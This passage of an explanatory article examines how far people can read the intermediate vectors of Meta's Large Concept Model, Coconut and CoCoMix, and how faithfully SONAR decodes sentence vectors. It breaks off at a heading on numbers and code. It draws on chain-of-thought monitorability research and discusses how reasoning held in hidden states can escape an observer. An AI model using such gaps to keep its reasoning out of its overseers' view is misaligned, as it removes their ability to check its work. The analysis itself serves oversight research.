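# Readability of intermediate states in concept-embedding and hidden-state reasoning models

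## What are the three designs, and what makes an intermediate state readable?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It computes its answer with vectors, which are long lists of numbers that a person cannot read directly. Many current models also write out their working in words before they answer, and people often check a model's reasoning by reading that text. Between December 2024 and February 2025, researchers at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, published three designs that do part of this work in vectors instead of words: the Large Concept Model (LCM), Coconut and CoCoMix. A person can recover something readable from the vectors of all three, but the designs differ in how much can be recovered, how accurate it is, and whether it has any bearing on the answer.

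### Tokens, hidden states and written reasoning

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector learned in training. The embeddings then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models, each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state.

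An output layer at the top of the stack turns the last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) write this step as softmax(*Wh*ₜ) in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, the paper that introduced Coconut. *h*ₜ is the last hidden state at position *t*, *W* is the output layer's table of weights, and softmax converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again.

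Picking one token discards much of the information in the hidden state. The smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has hidden states of 768 numbers, while a choice among the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary carries less than 16 bits of information. The forum essay *worries about latent reasoning in llms* describes this step as collapsing a many-dimensional vector into one token after every pass.

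Each position in a transformer can use the hidden states at earlier positions as well as the tokens written so far. But information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so a result that first appears in layer 12 at one position can enter layer 1 at the next position only through the token the model has just written. In a twelve-layer model, a computation that never passes through a written token can therefore be at most twelve layers deep, however long the text gets. Writing a token feeds a result back into layer 1, which allows up to twelve more layers of computation.

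A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes out in words before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that because information flows only one way through a transformer's layers, any sufficiently long run of serial reasoning has to pass through the chain of thought at some point. It likens the chain to working memory. It also makes the empirical claim that people can by default understand what passes through, because training on human text leaves models with a strong habit of using words roughly as people do. The paper does not claim that the chain is complete, since harmless-looking steps may appear in writing while other steps stay in the hidden states, and easy tasks may need no writing at all. It cites Coconut as an example of a design that could end the reliance on written reasoning, since a model that passes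 vectors to itself might not need to put any of its reasoning into words.

### Three papers from one laboratory

The LCM, released on 11 December 2024, predicts whole sentences. A separate encoder called SONAR turns each input sentence into a vector of 1,024 numbers, the LCM predicts the next vector, and SONAR's decoder turns the prediction back into text. In *Large Concept Models*, Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024) start from how people prepare a talk. A speaker plans a flow of ideas, which stays the same even if the wording or language changes from one delivery to the next. They wanted a model that works at the level of ideas, independently of any particular language and of whether the input is text or speech. In its announcement, Meta (2024) said the aim was to "decouple reasoning from language representation".

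Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is dated 10 December 2024. Where an ordinary model would write a reasoning step, a Coconut model feeds its last hidden state directly back in as the next input, without converting it to a token. Each vector fed back this way is called a continuous thought. To motivate the design, Hao and colleagues argue that most tokens in a reasoning chain are there for fluency and a few require hard planning, yet the model uses nearly the same computation on each. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which language regions stay largely inactive during reasoning tasks. Ideally, they want a model to reason without language and translate its findings into words only when necessary.

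CoCoMix, short for "continuous concept mixing", followed on 13 February 2025 in *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. It keeps ordinary token prediction and adds features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands, each of which usually gets a short human label. During pretraining, a CoCoMix model learns to predict which of these features matter for the next token, then inserts a compressed version of its prediction among its own hidden states. Tack and colleagues wanted to improve training because many tokens are superficial words like "the" and "a", and a model needs a great deal of text to extract anything abstract from them.

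Shibo Hao, Yuandong Tian, Jason Weston and Xian Li co-wrote both the Coconut and CoCoMix papers, and Coconut acknowledges discussions with Jihoon Tack, CoCoMix's first author. None of the LCM paper's twenty named authors appears on either paper, so it would be a stretch to treat the three as one research programme, though their shared vocabulary makes that mistake easy. "Concept" means a sentence vector in the LCM paper and an SAE feature in the CoCoMix paper, so "sentence vector" and "SAE feature" are safer terms.

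Only the CoCoMix paper presents interpretability as a main result. Its abstract describes "direct inspection and modification of the predicted concept", and one of its four experimental questions is whether the method makes a model easier to interpret and steer. Barrault and colleagues list better readability among the LCM's advantages, but they mean that its long-form output is easier for a person to read. Hao and colleagues devote much of their paper to interpreting continuous thoughts, mainly to explain why the method does well on planning puzzles. They state that a continuous thought is not intended to be mapped back to language.

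### Four tests for a readable state

"Readable" can refer to several properties, and a state can have one without the others. Research on written reasoning helps distinguish some of them. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) score a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on both legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). They used a language model as the grader and tested it by deliberately damaging good chains. Legibility fell sharply when they rewrote a chain in a made-up language or in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. When they removed an important step, coverage fell, but the remaining text often stayed perfectly legible.

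On hard tasks that they solved correctly, five reasoning models from 2025 produced chains of thought that averaged between 97% and almost 100% of the maximum score for legibility, and between 95% and 99% for coverage. Any replacement would have difficulty matching these scores. But Emmons and colleagues did not assess faithfulness in the usual sense of whether a chain reflects the model's true internal process, because nobody can yet interpret that process well enough to compare the two.

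Vectors need one more distinction, because somebody has to translate them before legibility can even come up. Four tests cover the ground:

- **Readout.** Is there any procedure that turns the intermediate vector into something a person can read?
- **Fidelity.** How accurately does the readout report the content of the vector?
- **Coverage.** How much of the computation that matters passes through the states that can be read?
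- **Faithfulness.** Does the model's answer causally depend on what the readout reports?

This sense of faithfulness is narrower than the usual one, which makes it testable. An experimenter can change the reported content and see whether the answer changes. Korbak and colleagues recommend the same kind of test for written chains of thought, where little change in the answer would suggest that the model doesn't fully rely on the reasoning it writes.

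An intermediate state can pass the test of having a readout and still fail the test of fidelity. Suppose someone asks a model whether the train from Leeds or the train from York arrives first, and a decoder turns one of the model's vectors into the sentence "The Leeds train arrives at 4:10." The state has a readout, but if the vector actually encodes 4:40, the sentence is fluent but wrong, and the readout fails the fidelity test.

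If the decoder is repaired so that it prints 4:40, the observer may still see nothing about York, because the model computed that arrival time in layers that no decoder reads. In this case fidelity is good but coverage is poor. Even if everything the model uses goes through the vector and the decoder prints both arrival times correctly, the vector may also carry a trace of which train the question mentioned first. The decoder omits this trace, and the model may simply answer with that train. An experimenter who swaps the two times inside the vector will then get the same answer, because the answer doesn't depend on the times the observer read, although they were accurate and the computation ran through the readable state.

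### One word problem, four kinds of trace

The table illustrates what an observer would see for a grade-school math problem: a baker fills three trays with 12 rolls each and sells 20 rolls; how many are left? No model produced these entries, and the CoCoMix labels are made up in the style of real ones.

| Stage | Ordinary chain of thought | LCM | Coconut | CoCoMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | "Three trays of 12 make 36 rolls." | 1,024 numbers, which decode to "There are 36 rolls on the three trays." | 768 numbers; likeliest tokens "36", "12", "3" | The written sentence, with labels at the token "36": "quantities", "baked goods" |
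| 36 − 20 = 16 | "After selling 20, the baker has 16." | 1,024 numbers, which decode to "The baker sold 20 and has 16 left." | 768 numbers; likeliest tokens "16", "56", "20" | The written sentence, with labels at the token "16": "quantities", "remainders" |
| Answer | "16" | "There are 16 rolls left." | "16" | "16" |

The ordinary chain needs no decoding because its text consists of the same tokens the model takes as input at its next step. Fidelity is therefore not in question, and an observer can go straight to checking whether steps are missing and whether the answer depends on the steps shown.

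The LCM column looks almost the same, which is the appeal of the design, but each sentence is decoded from a vector of 1,024 numbers. The model computes its next step from that vector, so if the decoder prints 36 where the vector is closer to 38, an observer can't tell from the sentence alone. This is a concern for arithmetic because Barrault and colleagues found numerical entries among the texts whose vectors most easily decode to something else after a small disturbance. The layers that compute each sentence vector from the previous one also have hidden states, which SONAR's decoder does not turn into sentences.

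For Coconut the observer has to borrow a readout. The usual one applies the model's own output layer to the continuous thought and lists the likeliest tokens, a procedure known as vocabulary projection. In the first row it gives "36", which is encouraging. But a list of tokens has no grammar. Nothing in it states that the model multiplied, or that 36 counts rolls. The "56" in the second row is what one gets by adding 20 to 36 instead of subtracting it. Perhaps the vector holds both candidates at once and the model will drop one of them later; perhaps the token is noise. The list cannot settle it. (The table also allots one continuous thought to each step, for simplicity. In their mathematics experiments Hao and colleagues used two by default.)

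Of the three designs, CoCoMix produces the most familiar text, but its labels are the least specific. The model still writes tokens, so it can write a chain of thought like any other model, and each position also has concept labels. Two examples from Tack and colleagues are "site address related" and "year/month related", which name a topic or a type of word. An observer might learn from such labels that the model is dealing with quantities, but the labels would be the same if it had computed a different number, such as 26.

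### What each team measured

The word problem compares the designs in a way that the original papers did not. Barrault and colleagues tested the LCM on continuing documents, summarising them, and expanding summaries into longer texts, using models with 1.6 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Their main summarising score, ROUGE-L, measures overlap with a reference summary. On a set of news articles, the larger LCM scored 36.5, against 36.1 for Mistral-7B, an ordinary model of similar size. They did not test the LCM on mathematics, and they list mathematics and code among the tasks where ordinary token models have an advantage because of their training objective.

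Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on GSM8k, a collection of grade-school word problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. On GSM8k, Coconut got 34.1% right, compared with 42.9% for the same base model with a written chain of thought and 16.5% with no reasoning steps. On ProsQA, which they built to require planning, Coconut got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% for written chain of thought.

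Tack and colleagues tested their models on general language modelling, using ordinary web text and a few reading and common-sense benchmarks. Their largest model, at 1.38 billion parameters, matched standard pretraining with 21.5% fewer training tokens.

These figures cannot be used to rank the designs, because the tasks, model sizes and baselines all differ. A summary's overlap with a reference, for example, cannot be compared with a score on logic puzzles. The figures also do not measure readability. A model could improve on every one of these benchmarks while its vectors became harder to read.

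## What can an observer see inside a Large Concept Model?

An LCM handles text only at its input and output. In between, it computes with vectors, only some of which SONAR's decoder can turn into sentences. Which vectors it can decode depends partly on the LCM's design, and Barrault and colleagues built several designs before choosing one to scale up to 7 billion parameters.

### From text to vectors and back

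A segmentation program first splits the text into sentences. Barrault and colleagues used Segment any Text, which predicts where sentences end even if the punctuation is missing. They capped segments at about 200 characters. The program breaks longer sentences into pieces, so a "sentence vector" sometimes represents only part of a sentence.

SONAR's encoder then turns each piece into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder and decoder are frozen, so training the LCM does not change them. This helps an observer because a given vector decodes to the same sentence throughout training.

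Next, the LCM predicts the vector of the following sentence. An input layer rescales each sentence vector and expands it to the model's internal width (4,096 numbers in the 7B model). A stack of transformer layers makes the prediction, and an output layer reduces the result to 1,024 numbers again. The LCM adds this vector to its context and predicts the next one. Every training document ends with the sentence "End of text.", and generation stops when a predicted vector points in nearly the same direction as that sentence's vector.

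Finally, SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vectors into text. It can do this in any of 200 languages without running the LCM again, so someone who reads Burmese but not English could follow the output.

The LCM predicts from the vectors, though, so an operator could leave the decoder off until the end and get the same output. Barrault and colleagues contrast their design with SentenceVAE, an earlier sentence-level model that has to decode each prediction into text and encode it again before it can continue. The sentence a person reads in SentenceVAE is therefore the model's next input, whereas in an LCM it is a translation of the vector the model uses as input.

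### How each variant arrives at a sentence

The simplest variant, Base-LCM, is a 32-layer transformer that learns by squared error. If a document's sentence vectors are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, training minimises

*L*(θ) = E[ Σₙ ‖*f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁; θ) − *x*ₙ‖² ]

where *f* is the model's prediction from the earlier vectors, θ stands for its parameters, and E is the average over documents. The trouble is that a text can usually continue in several ways. Suppose the next sentence is equally likely to be "She opened the door" or "She walked home", with vectors *a* and *b*. A guess *v* then has an expected error of ½‖*v* − *a*‖² + ½‖*v* − *b*‖², which is smallest at the midpoint, (*a* + *b*)/2. Nothing guarantees that the midpoint decodes to either sentence, or to a sensible sentence at all. Barrault and colleagues suspect that this averaging explains why Base-LCM's text is so much less coherent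 than that of their other variants. The decoder prints something in any case, and an observer has no way to tell from the print that the vector was a compromise.

*SONAR-LLM*, a later design, avoids the problem by changing the loss. During training, it passes each predicted vector through the frozen decoder and scores the vector by the probability the decoder assigns to the tokens of the true next sentence. The loss therefore directly measures how well a vector decodes to the right words, instead of its squared distance from the correct vector.

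The diffusion variants use a method from image generation. Training mixes a real sentence vector *x* with random noise ε to get α*x* + σε, where α and σ set the proportions. The model receives this mixture along with the earlier sentences and learns to estimate the clean *x*. To write a new sentence, it starts from pure noise, estimates the clean vector, moves part of the way towards the estimate, and repeats. Barrault and colleagues used 40 steps. Because the starting noise differs from run to run, the process can settle on one plausible sentence instead of averaging all the plausible ones.

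At each of the 40 steps, the model produces an estimate of 1,024 numbers that SONAR's decoder would accept, so an observer could try decoding each estimate to see how the sentence develops. However, only the final vector is clearly fit to decode. Barrault and colleagues published no decodings of the intermediate estimates, and the early ones would probably be poor, because when the input is almost all noise, the estimate with the lowest squared error is again an average over possible sentences.

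One-Tower diffusion uses a single stack of 32 layers. Two-Tower diffusion, the variant that Barrault and colleagues scaled up, has a contextualizer, which processes the earlier sentences, and a denoiser, which removes noise from the new vector using the contextualizer's output. The 7B model has 5 contextualizer layers and 14 denoiser layers. According to the forum summary *Distillation of Meta’s Large Concept Models Paper*, Two-Tower needs less compute because the contextualizer runs only once for each new sentence, while the denoiser runs at every step.

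All 19 of these layers do ordinary hidden computation. Their hidden states have 4,096 numbers each, so SONAR's decoder, which takes 1,024, cannot accept them as input. Between one finished sentence and the next, a calculation can pass through 5 + (14 × 40) = 565 layers in series. In Llama 2 7B, an ordinary model with 32 layers, it would pass through 608 to produce a sentence of 19 tokens, the average length in the 7B LCM's training data. The totals are similar, but Llama 2 7B produces a readable token after every 32 layers, while the LCM produces only a partly denoised vector after every 14.

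A diffusion LCM probably doesn't store much hidden reasoning in its partly denoised vectors. Each training example adds fresh noise to a real sentence vector, so training never rewards the denoiser for leaving information in the vector for a later step to use. The hidden states inside the towers could hold such reasoning, because training can shape them in any way that lowers the model's error.

Quant-LCM builds a sentence vector by addition. Barrault and colleagues first made 64 codebooks, each a list of 8,192 vectors, by grouping the vectors of 15 million English sentences into clusters. An entry from the first codebook gives a rough approximation of a sentence vector, an entry from the next corrects part of the remaining error, and so on:

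*x* ≈ *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₆₄

The model starts from a vector of zeros and adds one codebook entry at a time. Every partial sum is a valid but approximate sentence vector, and the decoded text gets steadily closer to the original as the number of codebooks grows. The team adapted a decoder to these approximations using sums of roughly 43 to 64 entries, so the late sums are more trustworthy than the early ones. The entries have no labels, and nobody has shown that individual entries correspond to ideas a person could name.

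| Variant | Fit to decode | Decodable in form, but doubtful | Internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-LCM | The predicted vector, where one continuation is much the likeliest | The predicted vector, where it averages several continuations | Hidden states of 32 layers |
| One-Tower | The vector after the last denoising step | Estimates from the earlier steps | Hidden states of 32 layers, at every step |
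| Two-Tower (7B) | The vector after the last denoising step | Estimates from the earlier steps | Hidden states of 5 contextualizer layers, once per sentence, and 14 denoiser layers, at every step |
| Quant-LCM | The full sum of 64 entries, and probably the late partial sums | Early partial sums | Hidden states of 32 layers, at every addition |

The diffusion variants also give an observer less information about alternatives than an ordinary language model, whose token probabilities show which other tokens were likely. A diffusion LCM assigns no explicit probability to the sentence it generates, so the closest substitute is to run it several times from different noise and decode each result. One version of Quant-LCM does produce probabilities, but only for unlabelled codebook entries.

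### The readable vectors are the output

Barrault and colleagues illustrate what they call reasoning in an embedding space with a summary in which the LCM turns five sentence vectors into two. An observer can read all seven vectors, but the selection happens in the unread layers between the five and the two. If the summary leaves out the most important of the five sentences, an observer can't tell why from the seven vectors. The model may have treated the sentence as a repetition of another one, or it may give too much weight to whatever comes first.

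The LCM's coverage is limited mainly because the vectors that decode well represent the output sentences. An observer can see what the model is about to say but gets no separate record of why. Seeing a sentence before the user does is only a small advantage, because anyone can hold back an ordinary model's text until a sentence is complete.

An LCM could in principle write out its reasoning before it answers, as in the baker example, and its sentence vectors would then form a chain of thought. Barrault and colleagues did not train their models to do this, but in *Let's Predict Sentence by Sentence*, Hwang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) adapted GPT-2 to do something similar. Their model predicts vectors for successive reasoning steps and uses their own sentence decoder instead of SONAR. They also built a tool called SentenceLens, which passes hidden states from the middle layers directly to that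 decoder and displays them as sentences.

One of their examples shows how much the finished vectors can leave out. The question asks why a hungry person would go fishing, and the options include "have fun" and "catching fish". The decoded reasoning steps drift towards recreation: fishing is common among people who enjoy the outdoors, people do it for fun, and people do it often. A reader would expect the answer "have fun", but the model correctly answers "catching fish". Between two of those steps, two middle layers decode to a sentence about catching fish as a direct source of food, which is a much better reason for the answer.

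This is a single chosen example, and Hwang and colleagues did not alter those layers to see whether the answer changed, so the sentence about food may not have affected it. The example does show that layers between the official steps can hold relevant content that never reaches a step's final vector in readable form. The same method might work on an LCM, though Barrault and colleagues did not try it. It would pass activations from the denoiser's middle layers through its output layer and then through SONAR's decoder, as a sentence-level counterpart of vocabulary projection.

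### A plan that an observer could decode

Barrault and colleagues experimented with a higher level of description. They envisage a planning model that would outline the next passage before the LCM writes it. In a first test, they used a single model for both jobs. At the end of a paragraph, it predicts a special "break" vector, then a plan vector that describes what should come next, and then the sentences of the new paragraph.

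Such a model needs training documents that contain plans, but these hardly exist. The team therefore split its data into about 320 million paragraphs of fewer than ten sentences and had an ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 8B, describe the topic of each. The descriptions had to be at most one sentence long and as short as possible without being generic. In one example passage, a villain named Voltar wrecks a neighbourhood to provoke Superman. A good description mentions that Voltar appeared and challenged Superman, while "Superman" alone is too generic.

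SONAR's decoder should be able to read these plans, since each one is a predicted vector for a short, ordinary sentence. An observer would then learn the topic of a whole paragraph before the model had produced any of it. But the paper contains no decoded plans, so it isn't known how specific they are or how often the paragraphs match them.

The experiment measured coherence instead. Llama 3.1 8B graded stories by the planning model and by a One-Tower LCM of the same size, trained on the same data for the same number of steps. On a scale from 0 to 5, the planning model averaged 2.82 and the One-Tower LCM 2.74. The difference is statistically significant but small, about an eighth of the spread between individual stories. Llama 3.1 8B also generated the topic descriptions, so it may favour text organised around the kind of topic it would generate. Its agreement with human judges was moderate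 (0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement), but higher than that of the coherence metric the team had used before.

A gain in coherence is also weak evidence that the paragraphs depend on the plans, because learning to predict topics might improve a model's writing even if it didn't use its plan vectors afterwards. A direct test would replace one plan vector with another and check whether the next paragraph changed its subject, but Barrault and colleagues report no such test. I expect the plan to have some influence, because the model was trained on text where plan and paragraph agree. Even so, an observer can learn from "Voltar challenges Superman" where the story is going, but not why the model generated that plot.

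An ordinary language model has no plan vector, but its hidden states contain some information about the text that comes next. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) trained a linear map from the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B at the break between two paragraphs to the SONAR vector of the next paragraph. SONAR's decoder then converted the predicted vector into text. A language-model judge rated 76% of these predictions as at least in a related subject area, compared with 4% for text generated without any context. Only 3% of the predictions matched the real paragraph in moderate detail.

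Pochinkov and colleagues did worse when they tried to recover an outline of the entire answer from the hidden states just after the prompt. The recovered outline matched the answer's subject at least slightly in 61% of cases, but its details overlapped even minimally in only 24%. They also warn that a powerful enough probe might infer a likely continuation that the model does not represent. The LCM's plan vector avoids this problem because the model produces the plan and then receives it as input. The planning design therefore offers a cleaner readout of the coming topic, though a trained probe can already recover a good part of the same information from an ordinary model.

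### Readability and editing

Barrault and colleagues expect the LCM's hierarchical structure to make long-form output more readable and local edits easier for a user. They tested neither claim with users. The 7B model's news summaries scored lower on an automatic fluency measure than those of ordinary models of similar size. Outside the planning experiment, the hierarchy has only two levels, tokens and sentences.

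The claim about editing is more relevant to an observer. A user could rewrite one decoded sentence, encode it with SONAR, replace the old vector with the new one, and let the LCM continue from there. If the later sentences changed accordingly, this would show that the model uses the edited part of the vector. A user can run the same experiment on an ordinary language model by changing a sentence in its text. The LCM's advantage is that each sentence occupies exactly one position, so replacing one never shifts the rest of the sequence. With the planning extension, a user could also edit a paragraph's topic before the model writes the paragraph.

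### The same decoder for images and video

An LCM accepts any vector in SONAR's space, so its input doesn't have to start as text. Qiu, Duquenne and Schwenk (2026), in *Unified Vision–Language Modeling via Concept Space Alignment*, extended the space to images and video. Their encoder, V-SONAR, samples eight frames from a video and condenses them into one vector of 1,024 numbers. They trained it on millions of captioned images and videos to place each one close to the SONAR vector of its caption. SONAR's text decoder can then turn that vector into a description of the video. They also fine-tuned an LCM, called V-LCM, on sequences that mix visual and text vectors. An observer can decode both its visual input and its answers.

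The descriptions capture the gist well. When Qiu and colleagues used the decoder's captions as search queries, the correct video came first 82.5% of the time, compared with 87% for the captions supplied with the videos. But another of their experiments shows that the vector holds more information than the caption. They had an LCM trained only on English text summarise videos of one to five minutes, each cut into short clips. The LCM received either the clips' original vectors or vectors that SONAR produced by decoding each original into a caption and encoding the caption again.

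The direct vectors led to better summaries for short, medium and long videos, and the captioned version got worse as the videos got longer. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the LCM uses visual detail that the captions drop. Errors added by the decoder could also explain some of the gap, since the experiment does not separate them from lost detail. Either way, an observer who read only the captions would have an incomplete or inaccurate account of the information the LCM received.

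## How accurately does SONAR turn a vector back into its sentence?

An experimenter can test SONAR's decoder by encoding a written sentence, decoding the vector and comparing the result with the original. Video clips are harder to test this way because nobody can list everything a clip contains. The sentence test uses vectors that SONAR's own encoder made from real text, whereas an LCM predicts its vectors, so the results are close to a best case for someone observing an LCM.

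### Training through a single vector

*SONAR* (Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot, 2023) starts from a Meta translation model with 24 encoder layers and 24 decoder layers. The decoder of an ordinary translation model can use a separate vector for every token of the source sentence. SONAR averages those vectors into one, and its decoder can use only that average.

The training loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

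*L* = *L*(translation) + 0.1 · *L*(squared error) + 0.01 · *L*(denoising)

The translation part trains the decoder to produce the right translation from the vector. The squared-error part pulls the vectors of a sentence and its translation together. Alone, it could be minimized by giving every sentence the same vector, but the translation part prevents this because the decoder could not translate from such a vector. In the denoising part, the encoder receives a damaged copy of a sentence and the decoder has to restore the original in the same language, which encourages the vector to keep details of wording.

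Denoising is the only part of the training that teaches SONAR to return a sentence in its own language, and it has the smallest weight. Duquenne and colleagues tried other mixtures of training objectives and used BLEU, a word-overlap score out of 100, to measure how well each decoder reproduced sentences in their own language. They also tested whether the English sentence nearest to each foreign sentence's vector was its correct translation. The candidates included altered copies of that translation, for example with a different name or number.

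| Training | Same-language reconstruction (BLEU) | Wrong English sentence nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 28.6 | 19.6% |
| Translation and plain copying | 94.6 | 65.7% |
| Translation and squared error | 27.2 | 14.3% |
| SONAR's mixture | 32.4 | 15.2% |
| SONAR's mixture, decoder trained further | 41.7 | 15.2% |

These are averages over 200 languages, many with little training data, so they are a poor guide to accuracy in English alone. Comparing the rows is more useful. When the training mixture included plain copying, a single vector held almost the full wording of a sentence, but vectors from different languages no longer lined up, and the score for translation into English dropped from 33.2 to 17.6. Duquenne and colleagues wanted a space organised by meaning and accepted worse copying to get it. SONAR therefore paraphrases partly by design, and not only because of a limit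 on what 1,024 numbers can hold.

The last row shows the result of freezing the encoder and training only the decoder. The decoder was trained to produce a sentence's translation from random points between the vector of the sentence and the vector of its translation. The reconstruction score rose by 9.3 points, even though the encoder's vectors didn't change. The score therefore depends on the decoder as well as the vector, and a low score doesn't prove that the vector lacks the information.

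One example is a long sentence about Dr. Ehud Ur, a professor of medicine at Dalhousie University in Halifax, Nova Scotia. The decoded sentence kept every name but replaced "chair" with "chairman", "cautioned" with "warned", and "early days" with "early stages", changes that few readers would object to.

### What auto-encoding BLEU measures

Barrault and colleagues score reconstruction with auto-encoding BLEU, or AutoBLEU, which is the BLEU score of the decoded text against the original. BLEU counts how many of the decoded text's single words, and how many of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the original. If these proportions are *p*₁ to *p*₄, then

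BLEU = *b* · (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · *p*₄)^(1/4)

where *b* is a penalty for text that is too short.

If the decoder changes 36 to 38 in the baker's sentence, "There are 36 rolls on the three trays", seven of the eight words still match, as do five of the seven two-word sequences, three of the six three-word sequences and two of the five four-word sequences. The BLEU score is (7/8 · 5/7 · 3/6 · 2/5)^(1/4), or about 0.59, usually written as 59. If the decoder instead outputs "The three trays hold 36 rolls", which is correct, the score without smoothing is 0 because the two sentences share no four-word sequence.

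A wrong number also lowers the score less in a longer sentence. In a 30-word sentence, one wrong number near the middle leaves a score of 91. AutoBLEU is sensible for comparing two decoders on thousands of sentences, but an average of 88 could come from a decoder that makes harmless substitutions everywhere or from one that copies most sentences perfectly and gets the numbers wrong in the rest.

### Scores on English text

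Barrault and colleagues compared the original SONAR decoder with one they fine-tuned for English. During fine-tuning, they added random noise to the vectors to make the decoder more tolerant of the errors they expected in the LCM's predictions. The test sentences came from Flores (a standard translation test set), news articles, books and web pages.

| Decoder | Flores | CNN DailyMail | Gutenberg | C4 |
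|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.5 | 75.9 | 70.5 | 75.7 |
| Fine-tuned on noised vectors | 88.0 | 87.6 | 85.6 | 87.5 |

The improvement is largest on books, at 15.1 points, and smallest on Flores, at 8.5. Besides being trained with noise, the new decoder had extra training on English text from the LCM's own training data, while the original had to handle 200 languages. Barrault and colleagues did not report results for a decoder with the same extra training but no noise, so the share of the gain due to each is unknown.

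In a test on about 500,000 sentences from 10,000 documents, reconstruction was also noticeably worse for sentences of more than 250 characters, which is why Barrault and colleagues capped the LCM's segments at about 200. They are not quite consistent about the size of the effect, since elsewhere in the paper they report an AutoBLEU drop of only 1–2% for long sentences.

Rounding the vectors reduces accuracy more. Quant-LCM, the variant that builds a sentence vector by adding up entries from fixed lists, can describe a vector with 64 entries, each chosen from 8,192. This takes 832 bits, compared with 16,384 for 1,024 numbers at half precision. With all 64 entries, AutoBLEU on Flores was only around 70% of its value for the unrounded vectors. Fine-tuning the decoder on rounded vectors recovered some of the loss.

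None of these scores measures how often SONAR reproduces a sentence exactly. Li (2026) counted this directly in *ReconSpan*, comparing SONAR with Li's own system, which also compresses text into vectors of 1,024 numbers but is trained only for verbatim reconstruction. Both systems had to reproduce 500 Wikipedia passages of each length.

| Passage length in tokens | SONAR, exact copies | SONAR, BLEU | ReconSpan, exact copies | ReconSpan, BLEU |
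|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.6% | 70.3 | 70.0% | 87.9 |
| 16 | 6.6% | 72.2 | 45.2% | 84.4 |
| 32 | 0.8% | 66.8 | 2.2% | 56.3 |
| 64 | 0% | 45.4 | 0% | 28.1 |
| 128 | 0% | 16.7 | 0% | 16.0 |

At 16 tokens, SONAR has a good BLEU score of 72.2, but it reproduced only 33 of the 500 passages exactly. Most of the other 467 may well have been harmless paraphrases like "chairman". The test passages also put SONAR at a disadvantage, because Li cut them to a fixed number of tokens. Many must therefore begin or end mid-sentence, whereas SONAR was trained on whole sentences. Even so, an observer who needs the exact words can't rely on SONAR to recover them.

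ReconSpan's exact copies of short passages confirm that vectors of this size can hold verbatim text. But its vectors reflect similarity of meaning less well than SONAR's, a tradeoff similar to the one Duquenne and colleagues found. When Li tested whether sentences with similar meanings had similar vectors, ReconSpan's correlation with human ratings on a standard benchmark was 0.43, compared with 0.67 for SONAR. SONAR also kept more of the text at 32 and 64 tokens, roughly the range of the LCM's longest segments.

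A small informal study found much more accurate reconstruction. *Investigating representations in the embedding*, a forum post from an AI safety training programme project, reports that English sentences seemed always to come back word for word. The roughly 300 test sentences were short and generated by a language model, so they were probably cleaner and more predictable than passages cut out of Wikipedia. The decoder did make errors on artificial sequences of more than about 30 tokens, such as misplacing or omitting a single word among many identical filler symbols.

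### Fragility

A vector can decode perfectly and still be close to vectors that decode to something else. Barrault and colleagues call such vectors fragile. To measure fragility, they encode a text fragment *w* as a vector *x*, add noise, decode the result as *w*′, and score how similar *w*′ is to *w*:

fragility(*w*) = −E[ score(*w*, *w*′) ]

*w*′ = decode( denormalise( √(1 − α) · normalise(*x*) + √α · ε ) )

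ε is a list of 1,024 random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of noise. Normalising subtracts each coordinate's median and divides by the spread of the middle half of its values, so that the same noise has a comparable effect on each coordinate. Denormalising reverses this. E is the average over noise levels and random draws. Because of the minus sign, higher values mean greater fragility.

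At α = 0.2, for example, the weights are √0.8 ≈ 0.894 for the vector and √0.2 ≈ 0.447 for the noise. If one normalised coordinate is 1.0 and its random number is −0.5, the new value is 0.894 × 1.0 + 0.447 × (−0.5) ≈ 0.67. The other 1,023 coordinates change in the same way, each with its own random number, and the decoder turns the result into text. At α = 0.9 the same coordinate would be about −0.16, with little of the original left.

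Barrault and colleagues did this for 50 million random text fragments at each of nine noise levels from 0.1 to 0.9. A fragment's fragility is the negative of the average score of its nine decodings, so an average of 0.43 gives a fragility of −0.43. This measure is better for ranking fragments against each other than for estimating the error rate on clean vectors, because the average includes levels at which noise swamps the vector.

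Similarity was measured with BLEU and with the cosine similarity between vectors from mGTE, a text encoder unrelated to SONAR. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, penalizes paraphrase less than BLEU does. BLEU fell faster than cosine similarity as the noise increased, which suggests that the wording often changes before the general meaning does. Both fell more slowly with the noise-trained decoder, so fragility also depends on the decoder, and it is a little misleading to call a vector fragile on its own.

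Fragments varied widely in fragility. Long ones were more fragile on average, but cutting a long sentence in the wrong place could produce short pieces that were even more fragile. Short technical phrases could also be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length. Barrault and colleagues found that the most fragile 5% typically contained web links, references, unique identifiers, text that switches between languages, or numbers. They suspect that such text was rare in SONAR's training data or that its tokenizer handles it badly.

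### Why numbers and code are difficult

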